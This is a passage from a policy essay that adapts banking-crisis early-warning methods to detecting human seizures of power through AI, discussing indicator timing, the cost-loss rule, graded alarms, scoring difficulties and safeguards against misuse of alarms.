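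The choice of window affects which indicator looks best. The table shows the ROC areas that Aldasoro and colleagues report for different times before a banking crisis.

| Indicator | 3 months before | 2 years before | 3 years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Credit relative to GDP | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Property prices | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

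Debt payments are the best indicator just before a crisis, when the information is least useful. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the published version of Drehmann and Juselius's paper, likewise finds that credit is a better indicator at longer horizons. Property prices are informative two years ahead but useless just before a crisis, because by then they have usually slowed or fallen and no longer signal a warning.

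For AI, the warning window should depend on how long the response takes. Suppose an indicator gave warnings 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 30 months before eight of ten seizures of power and missed the other two. Its ordinary hit rate is 80%. Inspectors who need three months for an audit could have used five of the warnings, so the hit rate for audits is 50%. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law could have used only two, so the hit rate for legislation is 20%. A warning that comes too late for a response counts as a miss for that response, but it shouldn't count as a false alarm.

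Drehmann and Juselius add that a good signal is persistent, because officials watch a trend for some time before they act. The gap between a developer's internal and released models would not be very persistent, since it shrinks at every release. A forecaster could require two consecutive high readings before raising an alarm and two low ones before cancelling it, but waiting for the second high reading would reduce the lead time.

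### When a warning is worth acting on

A response is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *D* be the damage from a seizure of power, *C* the cost of the response and *L* the part of the damage that the response would avert on average. If the probability of a seizure is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pD*. Responding has an expected cost of

*C* + *p*(*D* − *L*).

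The second is smaller when *C* < *pL*, so officials should act when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

This is the cost-loss rule. Drehmann and Juselius use the same reasoning for banks, where *C* is the cost of stricter regulation.

Suppose a seizure of power would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $5 million audit of who can use a developer's best model has a 5% chance of stopping one. Then *L* is $50 billion, and the threshold is $5 million / $50 billion, or 0.01%. If the annual risk is 0.1% before any warning, the audit is worth doing every year, whether or not there is an alarm.

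If a three-month halt to deployment costs $5 billion and has a 50% chance of stopping the seizure, *L* is $500 billion and the threshold is 1%. A warning as good as one from the Task Force's global model would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 0.45%, so it would not justify a halt. Two such warnings would raise it to about 2%, but only if they were independent.

These amounts are invented, and the rule is very sensitive to them. If the damage were $10 trillion, every threshold would fall by a factor of ten, and a halt would be worthwhile at 0.1%, before anyone had raised an alarm. People who think a seizure would be permanent might put the damage even higher. Even for banking crises, Drehmann and Juselius report a simulation in which realistic costs and benefits could justify focusing almost entirely on either missed crises or false alarms.

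Halting one developer costs it revenue and gives its rivals time to pull ahead, which could concentrate AI capability further.

### Graded alarms

An audit and a halt need separate alarms because their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. Aldasoro and colleagues use two thresholds for banking crises. The red threshold catches at least two-thirds of past crises. The amber threshold is lower and catches at least 90%, but it produces more false alarms. For credit relative to GDP, amber starts at 4 percentage points above trend and red at 9.

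An AI warning system could instead set its levels by the cost-loss rule. Each row below shows how much a response adds to the cost, and to the chance of stopping a seizure of power, when it is combined with the responses above it.

| Level | Response | Extra cost | Extra chance of stopping a seizure | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Yearly audit of access | $5 million | 5% | 0.01% |
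| Amber | Outside monitors, and a freeze on changes to access rules | $200 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| Red | Three-month halt to deployment | $5 billion | 50% | 1% |

Suppose inspectors watch 30 actors, such as AI developers, government offices and military commands, and each has a 0.1% annual risk of seizing power. At the global model's error rates, about six would be under a warning in a typical year. Halting deployment after every warning would cost about $29 billion a year and avert about $13 billion of expected damage. The amber response to the same warnings would cost about $1.1 billion and avert about $2.6 billion. Halting deployment only for actors with two independent warnings would cost about $5.5 billion and avert about $11 billion.

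Graded alarms are also useful when the timing of a crisis is uncertain. Goldstone explains that whether a medium-risk country has a crisis depends on triggers nobody can foresee, such as an assassination or a rigged election. An amber alarm lets officials prepare for a trigger without claiming to know when it will come.

### How long a test takes

Even if each of 30 actors had a 1% chance of seizing power each year, we would expect only 0.3 seizures a year. The first would take a little over three years on average, and ten would take about 33 years. At the 0.1% rate in the example above, ten would take about 333 years.

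Ten events are also too few to measure a hit rate well. An indicator that caught eight of the ten could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

In the meantime, whoever gives the lowest probabilities scores best. Suppose one forecaster gives each actor a 1% risk every year and a sceptic gives 0.1%. The sceptic's log score is better by about 0.009 points in every quiet actor-year, but the other forecaster's is better by log(0.01 / 0.001), or 2.3 points, when a seizure occurs. One seizure therefore cancels the lead the sceptic builds over about 254 quiet actor-years, or eight and a half years of watching 30 actors. Even if the true risk is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that no seizure occurs in the first three years and four months, which would leave the sceptic ahead.

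So a few years of good scores on this question provide almost no evidence of skill. Officials who want to know sooner whom to trust would have to score the same people on surrogate outcomes.

### Warnings that change what happens

A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the event. It then looks like a false alarm, and it can also make the indicator less reliable. Berg and Pattillo point out that a successful early warning system might stop working once its creators publish it, because governments and their creditors would react to its signals. They call this a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data may no longer hold when policy changes.

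Forecasters could make scoring fairer by giving two probabilities for an event before anyone acts, such as 2% if officials do nothing and 1.2% if they send in monitors. Scorers would use only the forecast whose condition came true. But officials are most likely to ignore the warnings they find least convincing, so the ignored warnings would not be representative of all warnings.

Random audits would give better evidence. Suppose that over several years inspectors audit all 40 actors that receive a warning and 40 chosen at random from those that don't. They find unlogged use of a developer's best model in 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. Inspectors are then four times as likely to find such use at an actor with a warning, and learning this doesn't require letting a seizure of power go ahead. The inspectors shouldn't know which actors had a warning, because they might search those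 harder. The audits test only whether the indicator detects improper access, but they would produce results within a few years.

Warnings can also be self-fulfilling. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes how market participants may cause a crisis after hearing that a system predicts one, presumably by selling the currency. Something similar could happen with a coup. In Singh's account, officers join a coup when they think enough others will, so publicly announcing that one is likely might lead more of them to join. Plotters who learned of a warning might also act sooner.

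A private warning avoids these dangers but is easier to suppress. The mildest responses could be public and routine, since a yearly audit of everyone doesn't reveal who is under suspicion. For amber and red alarms, the issuer could brief a few institutions at once and publish the reasons after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days.

### Who should raise the alarm

The people who can best see a warning sign are often the ones it warns about. A president's office knows which AI it uses, and a developer knows who has access to its best model, but neither has a reason to report itself. The alarm should probably come from a body that neither of them can dismiss or defund, such as an audit office with a fixed budget and members from more than one branch of government.

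The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes a joint exercise with the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators. The exercise covers tail risks, which are unlikely but severe events outside the IMF's main forecast. For each risk, staff try to show how people could recognise it emerging and which policies would then have to change. A warning about AI should similarly name a response, because an official who hears only that the risk has risen to 0.45% may reasonably do nothing.

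Officials may also do nothing because they distrust the source. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research by the US think tank fp21, describes an experiment in which an algorithm gave people high-quality advice. Participants with national security experience were more likely than non-experts to ignore it, and their forecasts were less accurate. Experienced officials will probably also ignore an alarm they can't understand, which is a reason to prefer simple indicators. Aldasoro and colleagues keep theirs simple partly for this reason.

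Settling the response in advance is also important. Mengesha and colleagues observe that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action. They see a partial answer in if-then commitments, in which a developer promises a particular safeguard once its AI reaches a particular capability. But developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a developer has crossed one. An alarm about who controls AI would be similarly hard to verify if developers supplied all the data.

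A government could misuse a warning system to gain the power the system is meant to guard against. It could declare that a developer's leaders were plotting to seize power and take over the company, much as rulers invent coup plots to justify arrests. A developer could raise the alarm about a rival to get that rival's model halted, or about the government to escape ordinary regulation. Whoever controlled the thresholds could also set them just above their own readings to avoid setting off the alarm.

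Some of this misuse would be harder if an alarm could trigger only responses that spread information or divide control, such as audits, disclosure to a legislature or extra approvals. An alarm should never allow a government takeover of a model or the transfer of one developer's contracts to another. A false alarm would then waste money without making anyone more powerful.

A halt to deployment is harder to make safe, because it hurts the halted developer and helps its competitors. The rules could require a court to confirm the halt within days, and the halt could expire after three months unless the court renewed it on new evidence. These limits would protect a developer from a president who wanted to cripple it, but they would help much less if the president was the subject of the alarm and had already stopped obeying the courts. An alarm about a head of government therefore has to come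 while the courts can still enforce their orders.
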